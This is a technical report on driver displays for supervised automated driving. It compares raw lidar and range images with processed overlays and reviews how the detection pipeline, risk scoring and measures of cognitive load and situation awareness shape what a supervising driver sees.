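# Driver Displays for Supervised Automated Driving: Processed Overlays, Raw Sensor Data and Cognitive Load

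## Supervised driving automation and the driver's display

Supervised driving automation is a system that steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene at any moment. Cars with such a system often display what their sensors and software have detected, such as lane markings, nearby vehicles or a pedestrian at the kerb. The two broad types are raw displays, which show sensor measurements or detector output with little interpretation, and processed overlays, which mark objects, predictions, plans or risks on a camera picture or over the real road. Designers intend both to help the driver judge what the automation has and has not detected, but both also take attention that the driver needs for the road.

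### What the supervising driver has to do

SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), provides the usual terms for describing how car and driver divide the work of driving. It grades automation features from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the whole task, on any road a typical driver could manage). The level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so a driver can supervise a Level 2 feature on city streets and use a Level 3 feature in a motorway jam on the same trip.

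At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed while it is active. The driver does the rest, most importantly object and event detection and response, which means noticing whatever matters on the road and reacting to it. A Level 2 feature also does a little of this, but by definition it cannot recognise or respond to some events.

SAE International defines supervising as monitoring the feature's performance, responding when it acts inappropriately and completing the rest of the driving task. In the standard's example, adaptive cruise control fails to keep its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and the driver notices and brakes. The example does not suggest that the car gives a warning. Automation errors that the car does not announce are called silent failures, and catching them is a large part of the Level 2 driver's job. The public chart of the levels, reprinted in SAE Update's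 *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), includes the instruction "You must constantly supervise these support features."

At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its operating conditions, and the person in the driver's seat need not watch it. That person must still respond to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a broken suspension part, and to a request to intervene, which the car must issue early enough for a proper response. In a 2021 interview about the standard in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, the interviewee said this means the car itself must manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation and only then hand over. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 4 as "system drives, you ride" in *Levels of Automation*. At this level the system also handles the fallback, and the occupant is a passenger who may sleep.

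A Level 2 car may well sound alerts, but its driver must watch the road without waiting for one. Under J3016, a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, and systems that inform or warn do not change that role. A better display therefore does not transfer any of the driver's duties to the car, even if it accurately marks a pedestrian with a red frame.

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, argue that the SAE levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities and at best serve legal or manufacturers' purposes. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how end users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels and found a gap between the clarity the taxonomy provides and what these groups understand. They add that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose. Drivers who have never read the standard will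 form their idea of the job partly from the screen, and a detailed picture of the surroundings that shows little uncertainty could easily lead them to think the car needs less watching than it does.

### The displays and where they sit

A point cloud is the set of 3D points where a lidar's laser pulses reflected off surfaces. On a screen it looks like a dark space full of coloured dots. Rings of dots spread across the road, a wall forms a dense sheet, and a pedestrian is a small upright cluster with no label.

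An object list is the detector's output as text or numbers. One entry might read "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right, walking at 1.3 metres per second, confidence 0.82". Software can also draw the listed objects from above, as plain rectangles around a symbol of the driver's own car. This top-down box view is easier to take in than a table, but it doesn't show which rectangle matters.

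An annotated camera view is ordinary video of the road ahead, with outlines or coloured fills added by software to the cars, people and signs in it. A mark is a risk annotation if its colour, size or symbol shows how dangerous the system rates an object. For example, a cyclist might have a red frame and a parked van beside it a grey one. In an augmented reality (AR) display, the marks appear attached to the real objects, usually through the windshield, so the driver sees the actual cyclist with a tint or frame that moves along with the bicycle. Tesla's generated view, a computer-drawn scene of the surroundings, does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

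Where a display sits matters about as much as what it shows. A centre screen has room for detail, but it sits low and to one side, so the driver must look away from the road to read it and then match the picture to the world outside. The instrument cluster behind the steering wheel is smaller but nearer to the line of sight. A head-up display projects an image into the driver's forward view, so the driver doesn't have to look down. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, give the virtual image of one Volkswagen head-up display as 217 by 88 millimetres, which is far too small to mark objects across a whole street. Full AR needs a display that covers the entire windshield, and even then the marks can clutter the view and distract the driver.

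In their own experiment, the researchers used simulated rides on video. When they coloured signposts as well as moving road users, usability ratings on a 100-point scale rose from 73.8 to 77.7 for the AR version and fell from 64.1 to 62.7 for a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. They attributed the difference to the extra effort of mentally matching each additional object on the tablet to the real world.

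Drivers also differ in how much information they want to see. Ulahannan (2019), in *Information Requirements for Future HMI in Partially Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 25 people after a ten-minute Level 2 drive in a simulator and sorted them into those who preferred a lot of information and those who preferred little. Participants also had different expectations of what the automation could do, which affected how much they wanted to know. Stated preference is therefore a weak guide to safety, since drivers may ask for little information because they expect too much of the car.

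### Cognitive load, situation awareness and calibrated trust

Cognitive load, or workload, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. A driver supervising automation can have too little of it as well as too much. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, a study of Level 2 drivers, describes the classical account of arousal, the body's general state of activation, in which people perform difficult tasks best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when it is very low or very high. Halin and colleagues note that automation can reduce workload so much that the driver disengages from driving altogether, while warning systems may increase it. A low workload score can therefore come from a display that is easy to read or from a driver who has stopped supervising.

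Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Most researchers who use the term follow the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) explains that her model treats these three activities as levels that a person goes through repeatedly. For example, a driver sees a cyclist behind a parked van (perception), realises that the van is blocking the cyclist's way (comprehension) and expects the cyclist to swing out in front of the car (projection). A supervising driver has to do the same for the automation as well, working out whether it has detected the cyclist and whether it will slow down.

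The three levels help classify displays. Dots or boxes can support only perception, whereas a predicted path drawn in front of the cyclist is an attempt to do the projection for the driver. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* reviews criticism of applying this scheme to driving. The critics think awareness on the road is better described as a cycle, in which people's expectations guide what they look at, and they revise those expectations based on what they see.

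Cognitive load and situation awareness are distinct but affect each other. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. But awareness can also be poor when load is low, as with a bored driver on an empty motorway, so one is not a reliable guide to the other.

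Calibrated trust matches what the system can actually do, so a display that raises trust in a poor detector makes calibration worse. In the study by Colley and colleagues, one participant who watched real street footage wrote that the overlay had revealed how bad the recognition still was, and that they had trusted the system more without it. That drop in trust was justified. Average trust in the same experiment was almost identical with the overlay (3.32) and without it (3.31), but an average cannot show whether individuals moved towards the right level of trust or away from it.

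### What the measures record and what they miss

The easiest way to measure cognitive load is to ask drivers to rate it. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task on scales such as mental demand, effort and frustration. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes the usual procedure, in which drivers fill it in after each interaction with a device. Because these ratings summarize the whole interaction, they can miss two seconds of confusion about a display, which may be the part that matters most.

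The detection-response task measures a driver's cognitive load during the drive. The driver receives a light, sound or vibration signal every three to five seconds and responds by pressing a button attached to a finger (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018, *Detection-Response Task*). Slower responses and more misses indicate that something else is occupying the driver's attention. Researchers disagree about how much the task interferes with driving. Stojmenova and Sodnik call this interference the method's biggest disadvantage, while the study of in-vehicle information systems describes it as minimal.

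Supervised driving poses a further problem for stimulus detection tasks. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, argues that these tasks suit high workload but become hard to interpret when workload is low. A slow response may come from an overloaded driver or a drowsy one. In the on-road study *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated*, drivers responded to about 95% or more of the vibrations, so the hit rate could barely vary and the researchers had to rely on reaction time. They also recorded heart activity, which is sensible when a slow response can mean either overload or drowsiness. The study's finding of no difference concerns automation rather than displays, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that supervising is less demanding than driving.

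Results for situation awareness can depend on the choice of measure. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much they could supply and how well they understood the situation. The total is understanding plus supply minus demand, so workload directly affects the awareness score. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots in a flight simulator scored 21.5 when they only had to fly and 18.0 when they also had a second task. Rated demand rose by 4.4 points, more than the 3.5-point drop in the total, while rated understanding did not change significantly.

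SART measures how aware people feel, which can differ from how aware they are. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews across several fields, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and tests of what people knew about the situation, though some found moderate ones. One explanation it discusses is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. People may also assume they were aware because the task went well, and a driver who never noticed a pedestrian can't take that into account when rating their own awareness. In the real-footage experiment by Colley and colleagues, the overlay raised the SART total from 16.6 to 21.0, so participants felt more aware, but the experiment did not test what they had noticed in the traffic.

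The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is such a test. In the driving procedure that *Cognitive States Matter* describes, the researcher pauses a simulation at a random moment, blanks the display and asks questions about perception, comprehension and projection, such as where the nearest cyclist was or which car was about to change lanes. The researcher then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that this interruption makes the technique hard to use in real traffic. The questions also reflect the researcher's assumptions about what a driver should know. If they cover only objects that the display highlights, the results will overstate how much the highlighting helps.

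Eye trackers give more objective data. Ulahannan's thesis lists three common measures: mean single glance duration, the proportion of long glances, and total eyes-off-road time. Long glances get particular attention because design guidelines include a two-second criterion. All three measures record only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at a hazard without noticing it. This limitation is severe for windshield AR, because a driver engrossed in the marks counts as looking at the road.

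Takeover time is the time from a takeover request or a hazard until the driver resumes control. At Level 3, it is measured from the request. A silent failure at Level 2 produces no request, so the experimenter has to measure from when the error begins or when it becomes visible, and this choice affects the result. Drivers who never notice the error have no takeover time, so an average over the others makes the display look better than it is. Takeover time also doesn't measure how well the driver responds. A driver who grabs the wheel in one second and swerves into the next lane has done worse than one who takes two seconds and brakes.

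### Why passengers are poor stand-ins for supervisors

Much of the research on these displays has put participants in the role of passengers. Colley and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did so. In their first online study, 32 licence holders watched five videos of a simulated city ride, each about 50 seconds long. In the second, 41 other people watched two videos of a real inner-city drive, each 3 minutes and 37 seconds long and filmed from the passenger seat. The researchers asked participants to follow the display of detected objects closely and then assess it.

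A passenger can safely watch a centre screen closely, but a supervising driver who does so is not watching the road. The same display could therefore raise awareness in a study of passengers and lower it in supervising drivers, because passengers have attention to spare and drivers need theirs for the road. Windshield AR reduces this problem by placing the marks in the same direction as the road, but the marks can still hide objects or draw the driver's eye to the wrong one.

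The two roles even have opposite criteria for success. Colley and colleagues expected people with good situation awareness to be less inclined to take over, so that the automation could continue driving. That is a reasonable aim in a highly automated car, but at Level 2 a reluctance to take over is dangerous whenever the system is wrong, and the driver has to assume that it sometimes will be.

Some findings from passengers probably carry over to supervising drivers. If people cannot tell what a purple patch in a video means when they have nothing else to do, they are very unlikely to work it out while supervising. But a display that people can read with full attention may not be legible at a glance. Findings on workload and how aware people feel transfer even less well, and researchers cannot learn from clips of one or four minutes how an hour of supervision affects vigilance. Simulator studies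 come closer to real supervision when participants are responsible for intervening and the automation sometimes fails without warning. Road studies add real consequences, so researchers cannot stage dangerous failures in them.

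## How sensor data becomes a picture for the driver

Before a pedestrian appears on the driver's display, the system usually goes through sensing, detection, tracking, prediction, risk scoring and drawing, in that order. Each step adds meaning but discards detail that later steps can rarely recover. For example, suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide stands at the right-hand kerb, 2 metres from the car's centre line, as the car approaches at 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

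### Lidar returns and camera pixels

Khanfor, Zaghouani and colleagues explain in *LiDAR for Crowd Management* (2026) that each point in a lidar point cloud has three coordinates and a reflection intensity, and that the points come in no particular order. Nothing in the data marks which points belong to a pedestrian and which belong to the lamp post beside her.

The number of points that land on her is roughly

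N ≈ (w / (d × Δθ)) × (h / (d × Δφ))

where w and h are her width and height, d is her distance, and Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring pulses, in radians. The product d × Δθ is the sideways gap between points at that distance, so the first fraction counts columns of points and the second counts rows.

If a lidar's points are spaced 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, the gaps at 10 metres are 3.5 centimetres and 7 centimetres. A person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall would then return about 349 points, in about 14.3 columns and 24.4 rows. At 50 metres both gaps are five times as wide, so the count falls by a factor of 25, to 14 points in about three columns and five rows. These figures are optimistic because the calculation treats the person as a solid rectangle that reflects every pulse.

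Beam spacing varies between sensors. Khanfor and colleagues report a vertical field of view of 22.5° for the Ouster OS2-128, a long-range lidar. If its 128 beams are evenly spread, they are about 0.18° apart. If the horizontal spacing is the same, a little over 30 points would land on the pedestrian at 50 metres. At 5 metres, this narrow field covers a strip only 2 metres high, so a level sensor 1.8 metres above the road would miss her legs below about 0.8 metres.

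*Visualizing Spatial Point Clouds* (Partovi and Iuricich, 2025) points out that a single scan also captures only the surfaces that face the sensor. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the scan contains no points for her. Objects that move during a scan appear distorted. At ten scans per second, a person walking at 1.3 metres per second moves 13 centimetres during one scan. The car moves a metre, though software can correct for that using the car's own speed.

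A camera records much more of her appearance than lidar does. At 50 metres, a camera with a sensor 1,920 pixels wide and a 60° lens would show her about 57 pixels tall and 17 wide, which is more than 900 pixels, compared with 14 lidar points. But the image is flat, so software has to infer her distance, whereas lidar measures it to within centimetres. Cameras also need light, while lidar works in the dark. However, lidar records no facial features, so a point cloud does not show whether she has looked towards the car.

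### Detection and segmentation

A detector searches the sensor data for objects and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence value. Segmentation assigns every pixel or point to a category such as person, road or pavement. Both methods label a pedestrian but discard most of the detail about her posture and surroundings.

Xiang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary Co-Driver*, built a complete chain from dashcam video to a head-up display and tested most of its parts separately. Their detector shrinks each image to fit within 640 by 640 pixels, which would reduce the pedestrian at 50 metres in the camera example above from 57 pixels tall to about 19. The software drops every detection with a confidence below 0.25, so a pedestrian detected at 0.24 gets no box, while one at 0.26 can get the same box as one at 0.99. Raising the threshold removes false objects but causes more misses.

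On a public set of street videos, the detector found 57.5% of the labelled objects, and 84.1% of its boxes were correct. The other boxes either enclosed no such object or were too far off target. Xiang and colleagues attribute the misses partly to distant pedestrians, who they say are often relatively safe, and partly to weather they had not trained the detector for. Distance offers less safety at speed, however, since a car travelling at 10 metres per second would reach a pedestrian 40 metres away in four seconds.

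The same chain uses segmentation to work out whether a pedestrian is on the pavement or in the road. One experienced driver checked 100 segmented images and put the accuracy at 97.0% for roads, 78.0% for people and 54.8% for pavements. The system can therefore box a pedestrian correctly and still be wrong about where the person is standing. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the prediction step may also go wrong by using walking speed.

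### Tracking and prediction

The detector handles each frame separately, so a tracker has to link the boxes over time. It gives each object an identity number and calculates its speed from the change in position. This takes at least two frames and usually more, because small position errors turn into large speed errors. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, a position error of 10 centimetres produces a speed error of 1 metre per second, close to walking speed. Averaging over more frames reduces the error, but the software then takes longer to detect that a standing pedestrian has started to walk.

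Xiang and colleagues' tracker keeps a lost object for 30 frames, or one second of video at the usual 30 frames per second. A pedestrian who passes behind a lamp post can therefore keep the same identity, but the tracker can also keep her on its list after she has gone. It also removes boxes whose proportions don't suit a pedestrian, so it might remove the box around someone who has fallen in the road. The tracker scored 74.7% on a measure that penalises misses, false objects and identity switches, and 80.3% on a measure of how consistently objects keep their identity. The researchers left out people labelled as part of a crowd, so these scores are a weak guide to performance at a busy crossing. Poor detection or tracking can also make marks on the display flicker or jump. Futurism quotes one account of a Tesla display on which cars appeared and disappeared and parked cars moved around.

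Prediction extends the track into the future. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. Suppose the pedestrian is now 14 metres ahead and walking towards the road at 1.3 metres per second. The car will reach her position in 1.4 seconds. By then she will have walked 1.8 of the 2 metres between her and the car's centre line, so the software predicts a collision. If the tracker still lists her as standing, the same method predicts that the car will pass her with less than a metre to spare. A delay of a few tenths of a second in registering her first step can therefore change which prediction the driver gets.

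### Time to collision and what it misses

The most common simple risk score is time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. Xiang and colleagues report that driver assistance systems typically use thresholds between 1.5 and 4 seconds for emergency collisions. A display could turn these into colours, with red below 1.5 seconds, amber from 1.5 to 4 and no colour above that. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the results would be:

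| Distance to pedestrian | Estimated lidar points | Time to collision | Colour if she is in the car's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 14 | 5.0 s | none |
| 30 m | 39 | 3.0 s | amber |
| 14 m | 178 | 1.4 s | red |
| 10 m | 349 | 1.0 s | red |

The data on her improve as the time to act runs out. The condition in the last column causes a bigger problem, because it leaves her unmarked while she stands at the kerb, outside the car's path. If she steps out when the car is 14 metres away, she goes straight from unmarked to red, but a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 17 metres to stop.

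Dropping the path condition would mark her in amber from 40 metres away, but it would also mark everyone else on the pavement. The rule can also understate the danger from vehicles. If the car follows 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, although the driver would have almost no time to react if the lorry braked. An object that the detector missed gets no score.

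### Learned risk scores

Alternatively, a learned model can judge which road users look dangerous. Xiang and colleagues convert their object list into a written description and pass it to the large language model GPT-3.5, which returns the identity numbers of the pedestrians it classes as risky. The model can use context that time to collision ignores, such as whether a pedestrian seems likely to cross. But converting the data into words loses detail. A distance of 14 metres becomes "medium", the label for anything from 10 to 15 metres, and speed becomes "slow" or "fast". The car in the example would reach a pedestrian in the medium band in 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. At half the speed it would take twice as long, but the distance label would be the same.

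Two experienced drivers rated the system's choices in 50 short videos. On a seven-point scale from extremely conservative (needless warnings) to extremely aggressive (missing warnings), the average was 3.07, so the system leaned slightly towards warning too much. Needless warnings in some videos can offset missing warnings in others, so the average does not show how often the system made either error or how many dangerous pedestrians it left unmarked.

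Agarwal, Chen and Dariush (2026), in *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding*, define risk by what drivers do. They collected 4,691 video clips in which a driver stops or deviates because of something on the road, such as a pedestrian crossing or a parked car. Their model learns to predict whether the driver will continue or alter course. To find the risk object, the software masks each detected road user in turn, repeats the prediction, and selects the one whose removal makes "continue" most likely.

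This approach can pick out a pedestrian at the kerb if drivers in the training data slowed down for similar pedestrians. The researchers also labelled whether pedestrians were looking at the car in 695 of the situations, since eye contact reduces uncertainty about what someone will do. They labelled only faces larger than 10 pixels, so the cue is weakest at long range.

The method can miss hazards. Each clip contains a single risk situation and the software names one object, but a real street may have two dangers at once. The software also learns from what drivers responded to, which may not include hazards they overlooked. With this model, a red frame on the display would mean that drivers tend to stop or swerve for such an object, whereas a red frame based on time to collision means that little time is left.

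### Drawing and delay

In the last step, the software places the marks on a screen or windshield, and it also simplifies them. Xiang and colleagues merge the frames of adjacent pedestrians into one to avoid clutter, so the driver can't tell from the frame how many people it contains.

An annotated camera view can delay the video until the marks are ready, so the picture and marks match but are both late. With windshield AR, the driver sees the real street without delay, so a late mark appears in the wrong place. If the mark for the pedestrian 14 metres ahead appears 0.3 seconds late, the car is already 3 metres closer, and without correction the mark sits about 0.4 metres to one side of her, which is nearly her full width.

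Risk scoring can take far longer than detection. For a two-second clip, Xiang and colleagues measured 0.19 seconds for detection and tracking, 3.86 for segmentation, 14.97 for estimating depth from the camera image and 1.76 for the language model. Because some steps ran in parallel, the total was 16.76 seconds. They estimate that newer components would cut this to 2.29 seconds, although the times they list for those components add up to 1.99.

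They argue that this would still leave the driver more than 1.5 seconds to react, which is true if the danger becomes apparent about four seconds before the car reaches it. The pedestrian steps out only 1.4 seconds before the car reaches her, so the warning would come too late. A display that draws boxes quickly but updates risk colours slowly could show her in a harmless colour during that time.

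### When the display and the driving software differ

In a modular system, one part of the software detects objects, another plans a path around them and a third controls the car. A display can use the same object list as the planner, so a pedestrian missing from the screen may well be missing from the plan too. The screen doesn't match the plan exactly, though, because designers may leave objects off the screen to reduce clutter, and the object list alone does not show how the planner will respond to a pedestrian.

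An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera input into a driving path or into steering and speed commands. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that, according to Tesla, training adjusts the company's whole network, from the controls back to the sensor inputs. An end-to-end network need not produce a list of objects at any stage. For example, the encoder in *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) compresses images from all cameras and several moments into a small set of tokens, which are lists of numbers. It does not first build an overhead map of the scene or a 3D grid of occupied space.

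Engineers can't draw these tokens directly as cars and pedestrians, so they have to add a separate output that decodes objects from the tokens or run a separate detector. Either can draw a pedestrian correctly even when the car's path depends on other features of the image. A generated video of the scene would have the same weakness.

*Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New 'Mind Of Car' Feature* (Nedelea, 2021) described Tesla's new display as letting occupants see what the vehicle sees. The company's current manual is more qualified. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that highlighted objects are priorities that the system is actively controlling for, but that the visualization "may not be a holistic representation" of everything the system takes into account. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* adds that the system may not always detect pedestrians or react to them appropriately.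 A display of detected objects can help the driver notice that the system has missed a pedestrian, but it gives little warning that the system will react inappropriately to one it has detected.

Researchers can test what an end-to-end model responds to by changing its input. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited camera images of 210 street scenes to remove the detected objects one at a time, and measured how far each removal shifted the path planned by the driving model Alpamayo 1. Cars had the largest effect in 37.1% of scenes, people in 22.9% and traffic lights in 19.5%. This is broadly what a driver would expect, although in one scene a tennis racket had the largest effect.

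The rankings were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. They had given the model a single still image and blanked the other cameras, so it may behave more consistently in normal use. Even so, a display that used this method to highlight the most influential object could highlight a different one each time the software ran.

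Some driving models also produce a written reason, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, that a car could show to its driver. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these reasons affect the planned path in four models. The researchers changed the meaning of the reasons, let each model plan a new path, and compared the result with a paraphrase that kept the meaning, to allow for the effect of wording alone. Changing the meaning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did, so the reasons had only a weak effect on the driving. A driver who read such a reason could be wrong to expect the car to act on it.

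In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tried to link a language model's description of the scene more firmly to the car's path. The model writes facts such as the state of the traffic light and the free distance ahead, and a fixed rule rejects or shortens any path that contradicts them. An engineer can trace each of the rule's interventions to a stated fact. When the researchers instead gave the same facts to two learned components as extra input, they detected no benefit.

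The rule's effect on driving is less clear. On difficult scenes, it raised the benchmark score by 2.4 points, but its 2.0-point lead over a control that changed the same frames without using the facts could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the lead over the corresponding control was 3.6 points and statistically reliable, so the accuracy of the facts probably matters. The language model missed about a third of the red lights in real images before a final round of training that partly targeted that error. Such a rule could let the driver learn why the car had shortened its path, but the stated reason could be false.

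## Point clouds, range images and object lists: what untrained people can read

With a raw display, the driver has to do much of the interpretation that software does for a processed overlay. With a point cloud, the driver must decide which dots belong together, what object they represent and where that object is on the road. Untrained people can do some of this surprisingly well, but in experiments they usually have more time and simpler scenes than a supervising driver has.

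### Why raw data is hard to read

Partovi and Iuricich divide reading objects in a point cloud into four tasks: detecting an object, judging which way it faces, identifying it and separating its points from those around it. They note that a point is rarely informative on its own. A viewer may be able to detect a distant pedestrian who returns only 14 points as a small cluster, but would struggle to distinguish her from a signpost. Lidar also records no surface colour, so the picture lacks brake lights, traffic-light colours and the contrast between a dark coat and a pale wall.

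Designers often colour the points to show properties such as distance, height or reflection strength. Drivers can't interpret the colours until they learn the scale, which may conflict with what they expect. If red means near and blue means far, a parked car 3 metres away is red and an oncoming lorry 60 metres away is blue, although the lorry may be the greater danger.

A range image is laid out like a photograph, but each pixel records a distance, shown as brightness or colour. If a grey scale with 256 levels covers 0 to 50 metres, each level spans about 20 centimetres. A pedestrian at 14 metres and a van at 15 metres then differ by only five levels, or 2% of the scale. Two people at nearly the same distance have nearly the same shade, so their outlines can merge if one walks in front of the other.

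The viewpoint also makes point clouds harder to read. Software can draw them from any angle, and engineers often choose one above and behind the car. From directly overhead, a pedestrian loses the upright outline that makes a human figure easy to recognise. The driver also has to match the screen to the road. A pedestrian 14 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right appears almost straight up from the car symbol in a top-down view, but through the windshield she is about 8° to the right of straight ahead, perhaps behind a parked van. Partovi and Iuricich point out that a flat screen also makes an object's distance hard to judge, even though the data contain the exact figure.

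### What raw data can add

Raw data can preserve shape that a box or symbol discards. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, design lead at the robotaxi company Waymo, explains that its passenger screen draws pedestrians and cyclists with lidar points because riders liked seeing the figures' arms and legs move. The points also show wheelchairs and crutches, which could help a supervising driver too, since someone on crutches may need longer to cross.

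The same technique failed for cars because the scan missed the far sides of nearby vehicles. They looked incomplete, "almost like an error" in Powell's words. Waymo's designers worried that riders would doubt the technology, so they replaced the points with flat blue rectangles. The rectangles are easier to read, but they don't show that the sensor has measured only part of each car.

Raw data can also show objects that the classifier missed. Chen's *Engineering Uber's Self-Driving Car Visualization Platform for the Web* describes an engineering tool that draws cars as solid models and uses point clouds for 3D objects that have no semantic label yet. If a mattress lies in the lane and the detector has no class for it, a display of boxes may show an empty lane, while a point cloud can still show a low slab across it.

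To benefit from this, the driver has to notice that a cluster of points matters and that the software has not labelled it. In daylight, looking at the road would usually be quicker. The points also would not show whether the car will brake for the mattress.

Sensor images have a clearer advantage at night. On a test track in Virginia, 18 participants in three age groups tried six vision enhancement systems. The results suggested that well-designed infrared systems can help drivers detect pedestrians in clear weather, particularly those in dark clothing or hidden by the glare of oncoming headlamps. But infrared images keep much of a scene's natural shape, so the benefit may not extend to sparse lidar points.

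### Recognising single objects from points

People need few points to recognise an isolated object. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025) showed rotating point clouds of everyday things such as chairs, lamps, pianos and people to 55 participants. Participants saw each cloud for three seconds and then chose from ten labels. They had practised on a single example, a plant.

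Participants chose correctly between 86.2% and 95.3% of the time, depending on the number of points. With 20% of the original 1,024 points, or about 205, they averaged 86.4%. A different group of 47 people saw the objects upside down and did worse, though still much better than chance. In another experiment, 60 participants viewed objects converted into blocks to disrupt local detail, and accuracy fell from 93.8% with the smallest blocks to 66.8% with the largest.

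These results suggest that the dots are not the main obstacle to reading a point cloud, at least when there are enough of them. At the lidar spacing used in this report's earlier pedestrian example, the pedestrian would return 205 points at about 13 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers in 1.3 seconds. Farther away, she would return fewer points than anything Fu and colleagues tested.

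Their task was also easier than recognizing objects in a street scene. The points covered all sides of each object, the rotation revealed its depth, and nothing stood in front of or beside it. Participants knew the ten possible categories, which did not include easily confused road users such as a pedestrian and a cyclist. The three-second viewing time also exceeds the two-second limit in design guidelines for glances away from the road.

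### Seven ways to show the same laser video

Researchers interested in military displays showed 12 people, aged 19 to 27, moving scenes recorded with a 3D laser camera, whose 128 by 128 pixels each measure distance and the strength of the reflected light. After about ten minutes of training, the participants watched a simple scene, in which two people met, shook hands and walked back, and a complex one, in which five people moved around irregularly and passed a bag between them.

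The researchers prepared seven versions of each scene. Three types of picture came in both grey and a rainbow colour scale:

- Distance pictures coloured each pixel by how far away the surface was.
- Intensity pictures coloured it by the strength of the reflection, which gave an image with more detail.
- Simulated gated viewing kept only reflections from a chosen range of distances, so people stood out from the background.

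The remaining version was a grey intensity picture with red marks on anything moving towards the viewer. Participants rated the versions on seven-point scales after each scene and later discussed them in interviews.

Participants rated distance pictures best for judging distance but harder to understand than intensity and gated pictures. The difference in understanding appeared mainly in the complex scene, although the test for this pattern narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.052). In interviews, participants described the grey distance picture as low in detail and said they could mix up people standing equally far away. The rainbow scale allowed more precise judgements of distance and direction but required more training. It made the intensity picture chaotic and mentally demanding.

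The researchers concluded that distance colours were hard to use in real time because viewers had to divide their attention between the scale and the video. They suggested a pause function for careful assessment, but a supervising driver has to assess the road in real time.

Comparing the grey intensity picture with and without the red mark is the closest this experiment comes to comparing raw and annotated views. Participants rated the marked version above all six others for showing who was walking towards them, which was the mark's purpose. They also rated it above the plain grey picture for showing people's directions of movement, but the two versions did not differ significantly for general understanding of the scene.

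These data are all opinions. The researchers didn't check whether participants estimated distances correctly or measure how quickly they noticed an approaching person. Participants also had no driving or supervising to do, so the ratings cannot show how much attention each picture would take from the road.

### Remote driving with video, lidar or both

Studies of remote driving provide performance data. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 participants steered a real, car-sized vehicle around a course about 40 metres long. Most were students, and 13 had little or no experience of remote operation. After practising until they felt comfortable with the vehicle and the course, they drove one lap with each of three displays: video from three cameras, a lidar point cloud seen from above and behind, and front video beside a top-down lidar view.

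Software partly processed the lidar display by removing points near the ground, colouring the rest by distance and drawing the vehicle's predicted path, which also appeared in the other displays. None of the displays marked detected objects or risks.

| Display | Workload (0–100, lower is better) | Usability (0–100, higher is better) | Lap time | Collisions per lap | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
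| Camera | 42.7 | 64.7 | 149.2 s | 1.53 | 44.8 cm |
| Lidar | 48.0 | 51.1 | 167.8 s | 1.88 | 27.9 cm |
| Camera and lidar | 34.6 | 77.9 | 144.0 s | 1.65 | 26.7 cm |

Participants reported significantly less workload with the combined display than with lidar alone. They also reported less workload with it than with video, but this difference was not statistically significant. Usability differed significantly between all three displays, and lidar scored lowest.

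The driving results were less decisive. According to the abstract, times were shorter with the combined display than with either single-sensor view, but the difference was statistically significant only in the comparison with lidar alone. Differences in collisions were not significant, and the camera display had the lowest average. Drivers got closer to the stop line with both displays that included lidar, which fits the idea that an overhead view helps with judging distance, but time was the only measure of driving performance with a reported significant effect.

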